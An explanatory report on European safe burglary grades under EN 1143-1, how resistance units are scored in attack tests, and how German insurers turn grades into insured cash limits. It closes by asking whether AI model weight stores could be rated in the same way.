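# European safe grades, insured cash limits, and whether AI model weights could be rated the same way

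## What a safe grade is, who awards it and who relies on it

A safe grade is a rating of how well a safe resists burglary. In Europe the grades come from a standard, EN 1143-1, which sets out how a team of testers attacks a sample with tools and how the attack is scored. The standard covers safes, cash-machine safes, strongroom doors and strongrooms, which it collectively calls secure storage units. The score is measured in resistance units (RU). *Secure storage units* (2012), an edition of the standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines one RU as the resistance that results from one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0. Those two weights make a minute with a noisy or hard-to-obtain tool count for more than a minute with a screwdriver.

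Each resistance grade requires a minimum score. For complete access, roughly an open door or a hole a person could climb through, the minimum rises from 30 RU at grade 0 to 4,500 RU at grade XIII. The highest grade for safes is X, which requires 1,350 RU; only strongrooms and their doors can be graded higher. In German documents, grade 0 appears as N.

Insurers use the grade to set an insured limit, the largest sum they will normally cover inside the unit. In *Technische Kommentare* (2024), its guide to old and new safes, the German testing and certification company VdS suggests a limit of €200,000 for a business that keeps a Grade III safe protected by an alarm system. A committee, a laboratory, a certifier and the insurer each have a separate job in the process that leads from timed break-in tests to that limit.

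### From test to policy

The committee CEN/TC 263 writes the test, and BSI, the British standards body, runs the committee's secretariat, according to the foreword of CEN's *Secure storage units* (2019), the current edition. Standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt that text by October 2019 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The committee does not carry out break-in tests or approve products.

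The maker gives the laboratory a sample and its drawings, which show the position of every bolt and lock, the materials, and any patches of special protection. The test team studies both to learn where the sample is weak and plan its attack. A leader directs the work, and a timekeeper does nothing but track the time and keep the log. CEN requires the team to choose the tools and plan it thinks most likely to produce the lowest score. Few burglars have the drawings, so CEN expects real burglaries to take considerably longer than tests. A grade ranks units against each other but is a poor forecast of how many minutes a particular burglar will need.

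VdS has its own version of the test, VdS 2450, based on the European standard. The public copy, *Wertschutzschränke, Wertschutzschränke für Geldautomaten, Wertschutzraumwandungen und Wertschutzraumtüren* (2021), leaves out the test methods to keep them confidential.

Because people attack the safe during the test, the result depends on their skill, as CEN acknowledges in its introduction. VdS adds that two laboratories following identical rules can reach different results because their testers differ in skill or have come to prefer different techniques. This is a problem because insurers base their limits on the result. Part of the remedy is accreditation, an outside check on a laboratory's competence, and another part is comparison between laboratories. Several certifiers and their laboratories belong to the European Fire and Security Group, founded in 1991, whose members run the same tests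 in parallel and inspect each other's work. VdS regards certificates from the group's members as equivalent, though VdS is itself a member.

A laboratory test has to be followed by certification because customers buy other safes of the same model, perhaps years later, rather than the one the testers attacked. The certifier approves the model based on the test, then returns to the factory at set intervals to check that production still matches the sample. In Germany, VdS both tests and certifies safes, under accreditation from the national accreditation body. CNPP in France, SBSC in Sweden and LPCB in Britain are also certifiers. Within the European group, one certifier can accept another's test results and issue its own certificate without a second attack, so a maker may sell in several markets after paying for one destructive test.

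Another mark, ECB-S, has a different parentage. A German research and testing association for safes and vaults, the FuP, set it up in 2002; the association now trades as ESSA, and its members are mainly makers and dealers. Outside laboratories carry out the tests behind its certificates. VdS, for its part, descends from the association of German property insurers. So one of the two marks grew out of the safe trade and the other out of the companies that pay for burglaries. (This account of ECB-S is VdS's, and the two compete.)

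A certified safe has a metal plate on the inside of its door. VdS engraves the plate with the main facts about the unit, which an insurer may need decades later when the paperwork is gone. If someone removes the plate, the unit no longer counts as approved. A strongroom has one plate on a wall and another on the door because the wall and door pass separate tests, and its maker must also certify how it assembled the room on site.

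EN 1143-1 classifies units by burglary resistance but doesn't limit the value of what they hold. VdS publishes recommended insurance limits for each grade, which it says are based on long experience shared with insurers and the police. It calls these limits non-binding, and each insurer agrees the actual figure with its customer, so the same grade can have different limits in different policies.

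Safe grades are also used outside insurance. EVS's *EN 1143-1*, a guide from the Estonian standards body, lists designers of security systems, banks, cash-machine operators and private buyers among the standard's users. Legislators rely on it too, and the German standards body DIN records that the weapons act of 2002 and its accompanying ordinance of 2003 cite the standard. According to VdS, German gun owners now need a unit of at least grade 0, though some older cabinets that the authorities had already registered are exempt.

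### What the grade leaves out

Fire resistance is tested separately from burglary resistance, and CEN/TC 263 has a different working group and different standards for each. To test a data cabinet, testers put it in a furnace heated to as much as 1,000 °C, drop it nine metres onto a hard surface, and put it back in the furnace. The result depends on how warm the inside gets. Paper can survive 170 °C, while a floppy disk fails at about 50 °C. These tests don't measure resistance to break-ins, and VdS treats a fire cabinet without a burglary test as an ordinary locked container, unsuitable for cash. A unit that has passed both kinds of test carries two plates.

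Locks have a third working group and their own standard, EN 1300, which sorts them into classes from A upwards. Each burglary grade requires locks of a certain class. Under the 2012 table, a safe needs one class A lock up to grade II, one class B lock at grade III, two class B locks at grades IV and V, and two class C locks from grade VI to X. When a safe has two locks, VdS wants them to open by different means, such as a key and a code, so that an owner can insist on two people being present.

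All this protects the door against break-in, but not against a burglar who knows the code. VdS warns that criminals know the factory-set codes of practically every code lock on the market and tells owners to change them at once. Its approval of the automated safe-deposit systems that let bank customers reach their boxes at any hour likewise covers only break-in. The operator alone is responsible for checking that the person at the terminal is the customer.

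### How Germany came to test its safes

Until about 1958, German makers classified their own products. They sold the heavy safes of the period as proof against fire, falls, burglary, explosives and cutting torches, but no outside body had tested that claim. What changed in 1958 is not quite clear. In its history of the rules, VdS dates binding construction rules for heavy safes to that year, but it also says that the heavy safes built between 1950 and 1970 followed no fixed construction rules and that nobody tested their design.

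The FuP began work in Frankfurt in 1967, and makers' and users' documents still mention it. Around 1969 it introduced firmer rules for the construction of three levels of armoured safe (D 1, D 2 and E) and three levels of vault door. These set minimum requirements for the lock, wall thickness, material and design. The FuP made spot checks during manufacture and issued a mark for the inside of the door. It offered only recommendations for the vault walls.

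A construction rule specifies what the maker must build. VdS gives the example of a rule that the outer steel skin must be at least 3 mm thick, and says that such a rule doesn't show how well the whole product resists burglary. A burglar will look for the weakest point, and a rule about the skin doesn't cover the joints, hinges or boltwork. VdS also examined cash-machine housings built to an American standard, some with a single steel wall 12 or 25 mm thick, and found that they could be opened in very little time. Most had a combination lock that was easy to defeat and a simple linkage behind it.

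The other difficulty is that workmanship varies. When VdS and the FuP sampled vault walls from the years of recommendations, they found those in northern Germany somewhat weaker than those in the south, although the same guidance on concrete, thickness and steel applied to both. Only an attack could have revealed the difference. Even so, the European standard for years exempted the body of the lowest grade of cash-machine safe from the attack test if it met set building requirements. CEN deleted the exemption in 2019.

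From 1978, attack tests replaced the German construction rules product by product. Testers had to break into a sample with mechanical tools and, for the stronger products, thermal tools as well. They expressed the result in *Widerstandseinheiten* (WE, "resistance units").

| Test rules from | Product | Minimum score in WE |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Steel cabinets C 1 and C 2 | 40 and 60 |
| 1980 | Cash-machine units (a weaker level followed in 1988) | 95 (weaker level: 60) |
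| 1982 | Armoured safes D 10, D 20 and E 10 | 100, 165 and 350 |
| 1985 | Vaults LT 1, T 10 and T 20 | 2,000, 2,400 and 2,800 |

VdS warns against equating the old WE with the European RU, despite their similar names, because they are calculated differently. Both start from the time an attack takes and weight it by the tools used. The old coefficients measured how efficient a tool was. The European tool coefficient mainly reflects noise, smoke and anything else that might give the burglar away, and includes the tool's power only in special cases. A separate basic value covers the difficulty of getting the tool, carrying it to the site and knowing how to use it. A quiet, efficient tool and a loud, clumsy one could therefore rank in opposite order under the two systems.

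VdS's own comparisons show that no single exchange rate converts WE to RU. VdS places the old D 10 safe, with its 100 WE, between grades III and IV, and the T 20 vault, with 2,800 WE, between grades XI and XII. Based on those grades' minimum scores for complete access, one WE is worth 1.2 to 1.8 RU for the safe but only about 0.7 to 1.1 RU for the vault.

VdS had to work backwards to match old safes even roughly to modern grades. It used the old score to calculate how long an attack would have taken with the tools of the day, then calculated the modern score for the same number of minutes with comparable tools from the current list. Products that had only ever met construction rules had no score, so VdS broke into a few and timed the work, though it admits the sample was not representative. The comparison matters because safes last for decades and many old ones are still in use. If an old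 model falls between two modern grades, VdS suggests that the insurer apply the limit for the lower one.

Germany began using the European scale before the European standard was published. In 1992 CEN/TC 263 agreed a draft, which the property insurers' association, working with insurers and the police, turned into the first VdS 2450. The FuP put the same draft into force under its own number. The first edition of EN 1143-1 followed five years later and covered safes, strongroom doors and strongrooms. The Swedish standards body's catalogue entry, SIS's *Secure storage units* (1997), gives the date of approval as 27 March 1997 and lists two Swedish standards that the new text replaced. The second edition, which CEN's *EN 1143-1:2005* (2005) dates to 30 August 2005, added cash-machine safes to the title. Further editions came out in April 2012 and April 2019, largely to keep up with new ways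 of attacking safes. DIN's *Wertbehältnisse* (2026), the draft of the next edition, was published on 31 July 2026.

### Model weights

Some of the most valuable property that companies now guard consists of files. A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable computers without having paid for the training, and can try to remove the developer's safeguards. The developer still has the original and may not notice the theft. Developers therefore restrict who and what can reach the weight store, meaning the computers, storage and procedures that hold the weights. Like a strongroom, a weight store has to withstand attackers who differ in skill, equipment and patience, and its owner may want to insure the contents. Could a weight store be rated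 for how much value it may hold?

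## How a Grade III safe earns its grade

To earn Grade III, a safe has to score at least 80 resistance units (RU) against an attack that makes a small opening and at least 120 RU against one that opens it fully. It also needs a lock of the right class and, if it weighs less than a tonne, anchoring that survives a pull test. CEN's 2019 edition of EN 1143-1 changed little of the procedure in the 2012 edition. Its foreword lists a new condition for cutting sheet steel and minor edits to the clauses on tools and timing, but no change to how the score is calculated.

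### Preparing the attack

Besides the drawings, the maker gives the laboratory a list of the sizes that share the design, every lock it may fit, and any material that gives off gas, smoke or soot under attack. The laboratory checks that the sample matches these documents. The sample must include any optional feature that could make the safe easier to break into, and the laboratory removes or switches off any that could add resistance, such as a time lock, so the grade describes the weakest version a customer can buy.

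The team then looks for the attack likely to score lowest. It can try ideas in exploratory tests, which don't count towards the required number of attacks. A free-standing safe needs at least two attacks, one for partial access and one for complete access. The team must also attack any part of the safe that is built differently and may be weaker, such as the area around an existing hole. Each attack starts on a part of the sample that earlier attacks haven't weakened. The team can abandon an attack once its score exceeds that of a previous one, because only the lowest score matters for the grade.

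CEN also allows only the team leader and two operatives to work on the sample, with no more than two people working at once. They may use only one electric, thermal or hammering tool at a time. They may not pick or manipulate the lock, because locks are tested under a separate standard.

### Timing the work and measuring the hole

The clock starts when a tool touches the safe and stops when the contact ends. Everyone present must be able to see the clock, and a sound or light signal marks each start and stop. Time spent freeing a stuck tool, tipping the safe over to reach another side, or briefly lifting a tool to change its angle also counts. Time spent moving a tool stand, clearing debris, waiting for smoke to disperse or inspecting the damage doesn't. Setting up the equipment, which the laboratory does beforehand, doesn't count either. The basic value of each tool already allows for its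 first assembly.

For two-handed hammering, the timekeeper instead counts blows and converts them into minutes at a fixed rate, for example one sixtieth of a minute for a direct blow with a lighter hammer. Any one attack is limited to 250 blows. This is one small part of the test where working faster doesn't lower the score.

The test team uses rigid gauges to check whether an opening is big enough. For partial access, it has to pass one of three blocks, each 150 mm long, completely through the hole. One is round with a diameter of 125 mm, one is square with sides of 112 mm, and one is a rectangle of 100 by 125 mm. All three have a cross-section of around 125 cm², so the shape of the hole makes little difference. A hand or a bundle of notes can fit through such a hole.

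The blocks for complete access are 400 mm long and nearly eight times as large in cross-section. The round one is 350 mm across. The team can also gain complete access by taking the door off, or by opening it to a clear width of 300 mm over at least 80% of the interior height. For a safe built into a wall or floor, pulling out the whole unit also counts.

Strongrooms have no threshold for partial access. CEN gives no reason, but it may be their size. By definition, every inside dimension of a strongroom is more than a metre, so a thief with an arm through a small hole could reach little of what is inside.

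### Anchoring and locks

Thieves can carry a light safe away and open it elsewhere, so free-standing safes of less than 1,000 kg must have at least one hole for bolting them down. The laboratory fits the anchoring supplied with the safe and uses a hydraulic jack to try to pull it through the wall or base. The jack applies 50 kilonewtons, about the weight of five tonnes, for grades up to III, and 100 kilonewtons from Grade IV. It builds up to this force over two to three minutes and holds it for one minute. The anchoring passes if nothing breaks or pulls through, and the result adds nothing to the safe's score in RU.

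Cash-machine safes face additional tests. Testers apply the force horizontally, near the top of the safe, after spending up to 50 RU trying to loosen any fixings on the outside. A separate tool attack targets the fixings, which must resist for at least 50 RU at Grade III. Thresholds for partial access are lower at the slots where the machine pays out or takes in cash, at 65 RU instead of 80 for Grade III.

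A laboratory can test the anchoring but cannot control how a customer installs it. VdS recommends that the maker's instructions tell buyers to agree the location and fixing with their insurer, because a poor installation could put their insurance cover at risk. The instructions should also warn that the approval lapses after a burglary, an attempted burglary, a fire or improper alteration.

A Grade III safe needs a class B lock, as well as a cable hole or some other provision for connecting an alarm. If the lock has no class, CEN requires the key or code to be available for the test. At the top of the scale, strongroom doors of grades XI and XII need three class C locks or two class D locks, and a Grade XIII door needs two class D locks.

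### Turning minutes into resistance units

Each attack yields a number of working minutes and a list of tools. The laboratory combines them with the formula CEN prints:

V = (Σt × c) + ΣBV

V is the resistance value in RU, Σt is the total working time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient of any tool used in that attack, and ΣBV is the sum of the basic values of all the tools. The laboratory rounds the result up to the next whole number, so 119.1 becomes 120.

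The formula multiplies all the minutes by the highest coefficient of any tool used, then adds the basic values. Suppose a team works for ten minutes with hand tools at 5 RU a minute and two minutes with a power tool at 10, and the basic values add up to 35. The score is 12 × 10 + 35 = 155 RU, enough for Grade III. Multiplying each tool's minutes by its own coefficient would give only 50 + 20 + 35 = 105 RU, which falls short. Using the power tool for two minutes doubles the value of the ten minutes with hand tools. The team wants the lowest score, so it has a reason not to use a stronger tool unless that saves a lot of time.

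The coefficient depends on the tool category. There are five categories, and an attack in a higher one may also use tools from the lower ones.

| Category | Tool coefficient (RU per minute) | Typical limits | Allowed in tests of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Small hand tools; electric drills up to 500 W | Safes and strongrooms |
| B | 7.5 | Larger hand tools; electric tools up to 800 W | Safes and strongrooms |
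| C | 10 | Electric drills and hammers up to 1,350 W; grinders up to 2,300 W | Safes and strongrooms |
| D | 15 | Rig-mounted machines up to 2,300 W; stronger thermal tools | Safes and strongrooms |
| S | 35 | Machines up to 11,000 W; the strongest thermal tools | Strongrooms only |

Basic values vary within a category. In the list VdS publishes, an ordinary screwdriver has a basic value of 0 and a crowbar up to 75 cm long has 5. An electric drill has between 7 and 25, and a drill stand adds 11. Each blade or drill bit used also adds a few RU, so a safe that wears out more of them scores higher. Lamps and similar aids have a basic value but no coefficient, because the clock doesn't run while the team uses them.

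The wording of the lists matters because testers and makers both have an interest in how the laboratory classifies a tool. The laboratory counts no RU for a screwdriver used to turn a screw, but 1 RU for a screwdriver used as a punch. If a tool is used in place of one with a higher coefficient, the higher coefficient applies. VdS departs from the European list in one place, adding a short lever worth 1 RU to stop misuse of the accessory entries.

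The score then has to reach the minimum for the grade. The thresholds for complete access are the same for safes and strongrooms.

| Grade | Partial access, safes (RU) | Complete access, safes and strongrooms (RU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| I | 30 | 50 |
| II | 50 | 80 |
| III | 80 | 120 |
| IV | 120 | 180 |
| V | 180 | 270 |
| VI | 270 | 400 |
| VII | 400 | 600 |
| VIII | 550 | 825 |
| IX | 700 | 1,050 |
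| X | 900 | 1,350 |
| XI | Strongrooms only | 2,000 |
| XII | Strongrooms only | 3,000 |
| XIII | Strongrooms only | 4,500 |

Most steps up the scale raise the minimum for complete access by about half, although the steps from VII to X are smaller. A step near the top therefore adds far more RU than one near the bottom. Moving from II to III takes another 40 RU, while moving from XII to XIII takes another 1,500. A safe has to meet both thresholds for its grade, so one that scores 200 RU for complete access but only 70 for partial access is a Grade II safe.

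### What the coefficient stands for

Safe makers often explain the coefficient as a measure of how powerful or effective a tool is. *Как проводятся испытания на устойчивость к взлому* ("How burglary-resistance tests are carried out"), a leaflet from the Russian safe maker Promet, describes it as an indicator of a tool's technical effectiveness. The leaflet covers a Russian standard with the same five coefficients. Chubbsafes' *Test Procedures*, a page for customers, likewise lists the size and effectiveness of the tools among the things that determine a grade.

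CEN instead ties the coefficient to noise, smoke and fumes, which raise the risk of discovery, while the basic value reflects the effort and skill a tool demands. For VdS, the basic value also reflects conditions on site, such as whether the burglar would find a power supply or cooling water. For example, a small, specially made tool belongs to category A and has the same coefficient as a screwdriver, but its basic value is 18 because a burglar can't usually buy one in a shop.

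A more powerful tool still lowers the safe's score, because it makes the hole in fewer minutes. VdS therefore expects testers normally to choose tools close to the maximum power allowed in their category, since the extra power saves time without raising the coefficient or basic value.

The makers' version has some basis, though. The lists sort tools by things that are easy to check, such as wattage, weight, length and oxygen consumption, rather than by measured decibels, so a more powerful tool tends to have a higher coefficient. Only the separate list for the optional T2 mark, which covers newer and stronger tools, includes performance in the definition of the coefficient, along with noise and fumes.

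The distinction matters most where nobody would hear the attack. If a high coefficient stands for the risk of discovery, the extra RU add protection only when discovery is a real possibility. In an occupied building, a burglar may well prefer 20 quiet minutes to ten loud ones. But noise adds very little risk in an isolated warehouse with no alarm, so protection there depends on how many minutes the attack takes.

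### Grade III in minutes

The shortest working time that a safe must withstand is the threshold minus the basic values, divided by the coefficient. For a category C power tool at 10 RU a minute, with basic values of 30, partial access to a Grade III safe must take at least (80 − 30) ÷ 10 = 5 minutes, and complete access at least (120 − 30) ÷ 10 = 9 minutes. With hand tools at 5 RU a minute and basic values of 5, the times are 15 and 23 minutes.

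| Tools | Coefficient (RU per minute) | Basic values (RU) | Partial access, 80 RU | Complete access, 120 RU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tools, category A | 5 | 5 | 15 min | 23 min |
| Power tool, category C | 10 | 30 | 5 min | 9 min |
| Rig-mounted machine, category D | 15 | 60 | 1 min 20 s | 4 min |

The same grade covers all these times. If the team has found the lowest-scoring attack, nobody using the permitted tools in the permitted way should be able to get in faster than the times in the table. A power tool lowers the score only if it saves enough time to offset what it adds. If hand tools take 23 minutes, this power tool has to finish in under nine.

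CEN doesn't allow the large cutting machines in category S in tests of safes, so Grade III is no guide to how long a safe would hold out against a thief who brings one. These machines have basic values of at least 245 RU, and a blade or drill bit brings the total to 315 RU. That is more than two and a half times the Grade III threshold, before any cutting time is counted. The grade is based on the assumption that very few burglars would bring such a machine for what a Grade III safe contains.

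Testers may use these machines on a strongroom, but even there the machines make no difference to the lower grades, because their basic value of 315 RU exceeds every threshold up to Grade V. At Grade VI, the machine has to work for about two and a half minutes before the score reaches the required 400 RU, and at Grade XIII it has to work for about two hours. Some thermal tools in category S have much lower basic values and can affect lower grades. The basic test also excludes explosives. Optional EX and GAS tests cover them, and the CD test covers core drills.

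A buyer with an alarm may want to know whether the safe will hold until the guards arrive. Suppose that takes 15 minutes. A Grade III safe lasts that long against the hand tools in the table, though only just for partial access. It doesn't last that long against the power tool. To guarantee 15 minutes of work with the power tool, the safe needs 15 × 10 + 30 = 180 RU. That is Grade IV if the buyer is worried about complete access and Grade V if a hand-sized hole would be enough to empty the safe. How many minutes a given RU rating provides therefore depends on the tools the buyer expects.

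Some standards grade directly by how many minutes a product resists attack. ESSA's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020) compares more than 50 burglary standards, old and current, and gives the American vault standard UL 608 as the clearest example. UL 608 has four classes, all tested with the same tools. A class M door resists for 15 minutes and a class 3 door for two hours, so a customer can match the door to the alarm response time.

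ESSA finds three main faults in this approach. A minute with a screwdriver counts the same as a minute with a heavy machine that might set off the alarm. Testers will nearly always pick the fastest tool on the list, so a customer who only fears crowbars pays for protection against much more. And the number of blades or discs an attack uses up makes no difference. ESSA calls the European method a "risk concept" and considers it the closest to a real burglary. ESSA is the safe trade's association and its members sell safes graded this way, so it isn't neutral, but its objections are valid regardless. As the table above shows, a safe that resists hand tools for 23 minutes may resist a machine for four, a difference that a single time would hide.

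The drawback of the European approach is that a committee has to choose the weights given to tools. ESSA admits that the choice is subjective and takes compromise, which slows down revisions, and that the weights need checking every few years because the risks change. The choice also affects how long a safe must resist attack. If the committee had set the coefficient of the power tool at 12 instead of 10, a Grade III safe would only have to withstand it for seven and a half minutes. If it had set the basic values at 20 instead of 30, the safe would have to last ten minutes.

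### Burglars and other laboratories

CEN expects real burglaries to take considerably longer than tests. ESSA says a laboratory is usually several times faster than a burglar because its staff break into safes regularly, study the drawings and have several attempts, but it gives no measurements. Part of the gap comes from the test rules, which exclude time spent setting up, clearing debris and moving equipment. A burglar might therefore spend far longer in the building than the nine minutes counted in a test.

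A few of the rules restrict the test team in ways that don't apply to a gang. A gang may have more people, can use more than one power tool at a time, and can bring equipment that the laboratory may not use on a safe. It is reasonable to expect a typical burglar with typical tools to take longer than the test team, but that expectation is less reliable for a well-equipped group that has practised on the same model.

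The other weakness is that a different team might produce a different score. A more skilled team works faster and is more likely to find the safe's weak point. A team that misses the weak point always reports too high a minimum. The score is therefore the lowest that one team found, and a later team may find a lower one.

Grade III safes score between 120 and 180 RU for complete access. A safe that scored 150 RU with the power tool from the example would score 120 if the team worked a quarter faster, and any Grade III safe that had scored below 150 would drop to Grade II. If scores were spread evenly over the range, half the safes would change grade. The real share could be higher, because extra steel and concrete cost money and makers have little reason to build far above the minimum.

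CEN warns in its 2024 standard for deposit systems, which uses a corresponding set of grades, that laboratories' results "may differ too much" unless the laboratories work together. It gives no figure for how much they differ.

Giving several laboratories the same thing to attack shows how much their results vary. a&s Adria's *Rigorous SECOTA test for the security of safes* describes such a comparison and presents it as the largest independent one so far under EN 1143-1. Each laboratory receives an identical set of 16 specimens, ranging from plain metal sheets to high-strength armour, and carries out 35 tests on them under outside supervision. Because the specimens match, differences in the results should come mainly from the people and their tools. The specimens are barrier materials, so the comparison can show how consistently laboratories cut and time, but not how well they search a complete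 safe for its weakest point. The comparison's project manager, Falko Adomat, is also ESSA's deputy managing director and wrote ESSA's paper on classification.

Taking people out of the test would make it more repeatable. Machines already test security glass, for example by swinging an axe at a pane, and the glass's class depends on the number of blows. ESSA finds that laboratories usually agree on the results of machine tests, but that buyers learn less about burglary from them because a machine can't react to what it meets as a skilled burglar does. Such tests are less useful the more complicated the product is. In 2012 CEN wrote that machine tests for safes were under development and might enter the standard at its next revision, and it repeated the same sentence in 2019.

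## The German table of insured limits

Germany's insured limits come from tables in VdS's guide to safes. Households, businesses and banks have separate tables, and the sums differ so much between them that a safe's grade alone doesn't determine its limit. The current edition took effect on 1 June 2024, and VdS was still supplying it in September 2026. The only changes this edition lists from the May 2022 one are editorial changes and the deletion of a section on cash machines, so the limits are probably more than four years old.

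Insurers use these sums to assess risks but aren't bound by them, according to VdS's consumer page *Protect your valuables*. The Bremen police leaflet *Tresore* (2014) advises people to check their insurer's requirements before buying a safe, because the sum covered depends on who uses the safe and whether there is an alarm.

### Limits by grade and user

| Grade | Household safe, no alarm (€) | Household safe, alarm (€) | Business safe or strongroom, alarm (€) | Bank strongroom, alarm (€) |
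|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| I | 65,000 | 130,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| II | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| III | 200,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| IV | 400,000 | 800,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| V | – | – | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| VI | – | – | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| VII | – | – | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| VIII | – | – | Ask head office | 1,500,000 |
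| IX | – | – | Ask head office | 3,000,000 |
| X | – | – | Ask head office | 4,000,000 |
| XI | – | – | Ask head office | 5,000,000 |
| XII | – | – | Ask head office | 7,500,000 |
| XIII | – | – | Ask head office | 10,000,000 |

For businesses, the figures stop at Grade VII and €1 million. Above that, VdS recommends asking the insurer's head office to set the limit. Bank safes follow the business column, but bank strongrooms have a printed limit at every grade. At Grade IV and above, a safe with the optional core-drill mark gets the next grade's limit.

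VdS warns that the low grades in the bank column, safes up to Grade II and strongrooms up to Grade IV, are unsuitable for keeping a bank's valuables outside business hours. The warning covers a Grade IV strongroom, which needs 180 RU for complete access, but not a Grade III safe, which needs only 120. VdS doesn't explain the difference, but it may set a higher standard for strongrooms because they usually hold more.

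Safes for cash machines have the same limits as other safes up to Grade IV and lower limits from Grade V. At Grade VII the limit is €750,000 instead of €1 million. VdS gives no reason for this either, but it may be that cash machines often stand where anyone can walk up to them.

Without an alarm, business and bank limits fall by half and are capped at €1 million for bank strongrooms and €500,000 for everything else. The cap makes no difference to businesses up to Grade VII, where half the limit is exactly €500,000. For bank strongrooms, half the limit would be €1.5 million at Grade IX and €5 million at Grade XIII, but the cap reduces both to €1 million.

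The test scores suggest why. The large cutting machines that laboratories may use on strongrooms need at least 21 minutes of work to get through a Grade IX wall and about two hours at Grade XIII. Burglars in an empty bank at the weekend have time to cut through either wall if no alarm brings anyone. The extra steel and concrete are worth paying for only if an alarm brings someone within two hours.

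### One safe, several limits

The same Grade III safe, with the same steel, lock and score in RU, can have three different insured limits. The limit is €100,000 in a business without an alarm, €200,000 in a business with an alarm or a household without one, and €400,000 in a household with an alarm.

The gap between household and business limits also varies by grade. With an alarm, the household limit is four times the business limit at Grade 0, twice at Grades II and III, and a little under three times at Grade IV. VdS doesn't explain why household limits are higher. One plausible reason is that burglars expect to find cash in a shop and know when the shop is empty, whereas few know which houses contain a safe. The household figures apply only to purely private use, so someone who keeps a shop's takings in a safe at home can't rely on them.

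Below Grade 0, the business limit is sometimes higher than the household limit. The limit for an ordinary locked cupboard is €1,000 in a household and €2,500 in a business. Security cabinets, which have passed a lighter attack test than safes, have a household limit of €5,000 or €30,000, depending on their class. In a business, they count as ordinary locked cupboards. An alarm doesn't raise any of these limits.

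The building matters too. VdS's *Sicherungsrichtlinien für Geschäfte und Betriebe* (2014), a set of security guidelines for businesses, sorts trades into six security classes, each with its own requirements for protecting the premises. If one site houses several trades, the highest class should apply to the whole site. A site may need more protection if it is in an exposed location, holds an unusual concentration of valuables or has a history of losses. Polizei Bremen recommends installing burglar-resistant doors and windows before buying a safe.

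For a business safe to qualify for the full limit, VdS requires an approved alarm system that detects someone breaking through any side or carrying the safe away, and that monitors whether the door is closed and locked. A motion detector in the corridor wouldn't be enough. The limit therefore depends on the alarm, the premises and the user as well as the safe.

### Euros per resistance unit

Dividing each limit by the minimum score for complete access gives the insured value per RU. The table uses the business limits with an alarm up to Grade VII and the bank strongroom limits for higher grades.

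| Grade | Complete access (RU) | Limit with alarm (€) | Euros per RU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20,000 | 670 |
| I | 50 | 40,000 | 800 |
| II | 80 | 100,000 | 1,250 |
| III | 120 | 200,000 | 1,670 |
| IV | 180 | 300,000 | 1,670 |
| V | 270 | 500,000 | 1,850 |
| VI | 400 | 750,000 | 1,880 |
| VII | 600 | 1,000,000 | 1,670 |
| VIII | 825 | 1,500,000 | 1,820 |
| IX | 1,050 | 3,000,000 | 2,860 |
| X | 1,350 | 4,000,000 | 2,960 |
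| XI | 2,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,500 |
| XII | 3,000 | 7,500,000 | 2,500 |
| XIII | 4,500 | 10,000,000 | 2,220 |

The ratio more than doubles from Grade 0 to Grade III and then stays between about €1,670 and €1,880 up to Grade VII. From Grade III to Grade VII, the limit and the score both rise fivefold, so the people who set the limits in effect treated resistance as roughly proportional to the value it can protect.

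Both scales consist of round numbers and tend to rise by about half from one grade to the next. Any two scales built that way will have a fairly steady ratio, even if nobody has checked either against real burglaries, so the steady ratio here may mean little. VdS doesn't present the limits as the result of a formula.

The figure of €1,670 per resistance unit depends on which thresholds and insured limits are used. With the thresholds for partial access in VdS's guide, the ratio from Grade III to Grade VII lies between €2,500 and about €2,940. (The top figure is for Grade V and uses the guide's 170 RU; the European standard's 180 RU would give €2,780.) With the household limits for a Grade III safe with an alarm, the ratio is €3,330 for complete access. The calculation also uses the minimum score for each grade and ignores any resistance above it, so a Grade III safe that scored 170 RU is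 treated the same as one that scored 120, and both have the same limit.

The ratio may be low at the bottom of the scale because basic values make up more of a low score than of a high one. The category C power tool from the earlier example, with basic values of 30 RU and a coefficient of 10, needs two minutes to reach the threshold for Grade I and 57 minutes to reach the threshold for Grade VII. The insured limit per minute is therefore €20,000 for Grade I and about €17,500 for Grade VII, and the grades in between all fall between €20,000 and €22,200. From Grade I upwards, the limits are close to proportional to the time this tool needs.

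The result depends on the tool, though. With hand tools at 5 RU a minute and basic values of 5, the limit per minute nearly doubles between Grade I and Grade III. The close fit for one realistic tool doesn't show that anyone designed the limits around it.

### A simple model of expected loss

An insurer wants to know how much it will pay out in an average year. For a single safe, a simple model is:

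expected yearly loss = attack frequency × chance of success × value held

All the numbers in this example are invented. Burglars attack a certain kind of business safe once every 100 years on average, or 0.01 times a year. If nobody disturbs them, they open the safe before morning in 60% of attacks. With €100,000 inside, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.6 × €100,000 = €600 a year.

Now the owner installs an alarm, and guards arrive 20 minutes after the burglars start work. Half of the burglars who would have succeeded need longer than that, so the chance of success falls to 30%. The insurer can then cover €200,000 for the same expected loss of €600, even though the safe itself is no stronger.

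The example's numbers were chosen to reproduce the doubling in VdS's tables. The example is more useful for showing the effect of a different safe or response time. If the guards took 40 minutes and 45% of burglars finished before they arrived, an insured limit of only about €133,000 would give the same expected loss. The next table keeps the guards at 20 minutes and varies the container, again with invented numbers.

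| Container | Chance of success, no alarm | Chance of success, alarm | Increase in justified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light steel cabinet | 90% | 90% | None |
| Grade III safe | 60% | 30% | 2 times |
| Grade VII safe | 40% | 4% | 10 times |

Most burglars can open the light cabinet in a few minutes, so guards who arrive after 20 minutes find it empty. This fits VdS's decision to give no credit for an alarm below Grade 0. Under the model, an alarm should also be worth more on a strong safe than on a weak one, but VdS applies the same factor of two from Grade 0 to Grade VII, and the table of limits does not include response time. A flat factor is easy to use, but it probably gives too much credit to an alarm on a weak safe far from the nearest guards, and too little to one on a strong safe nearby. The caps for units without an alarm partly correct this for the highest grades.

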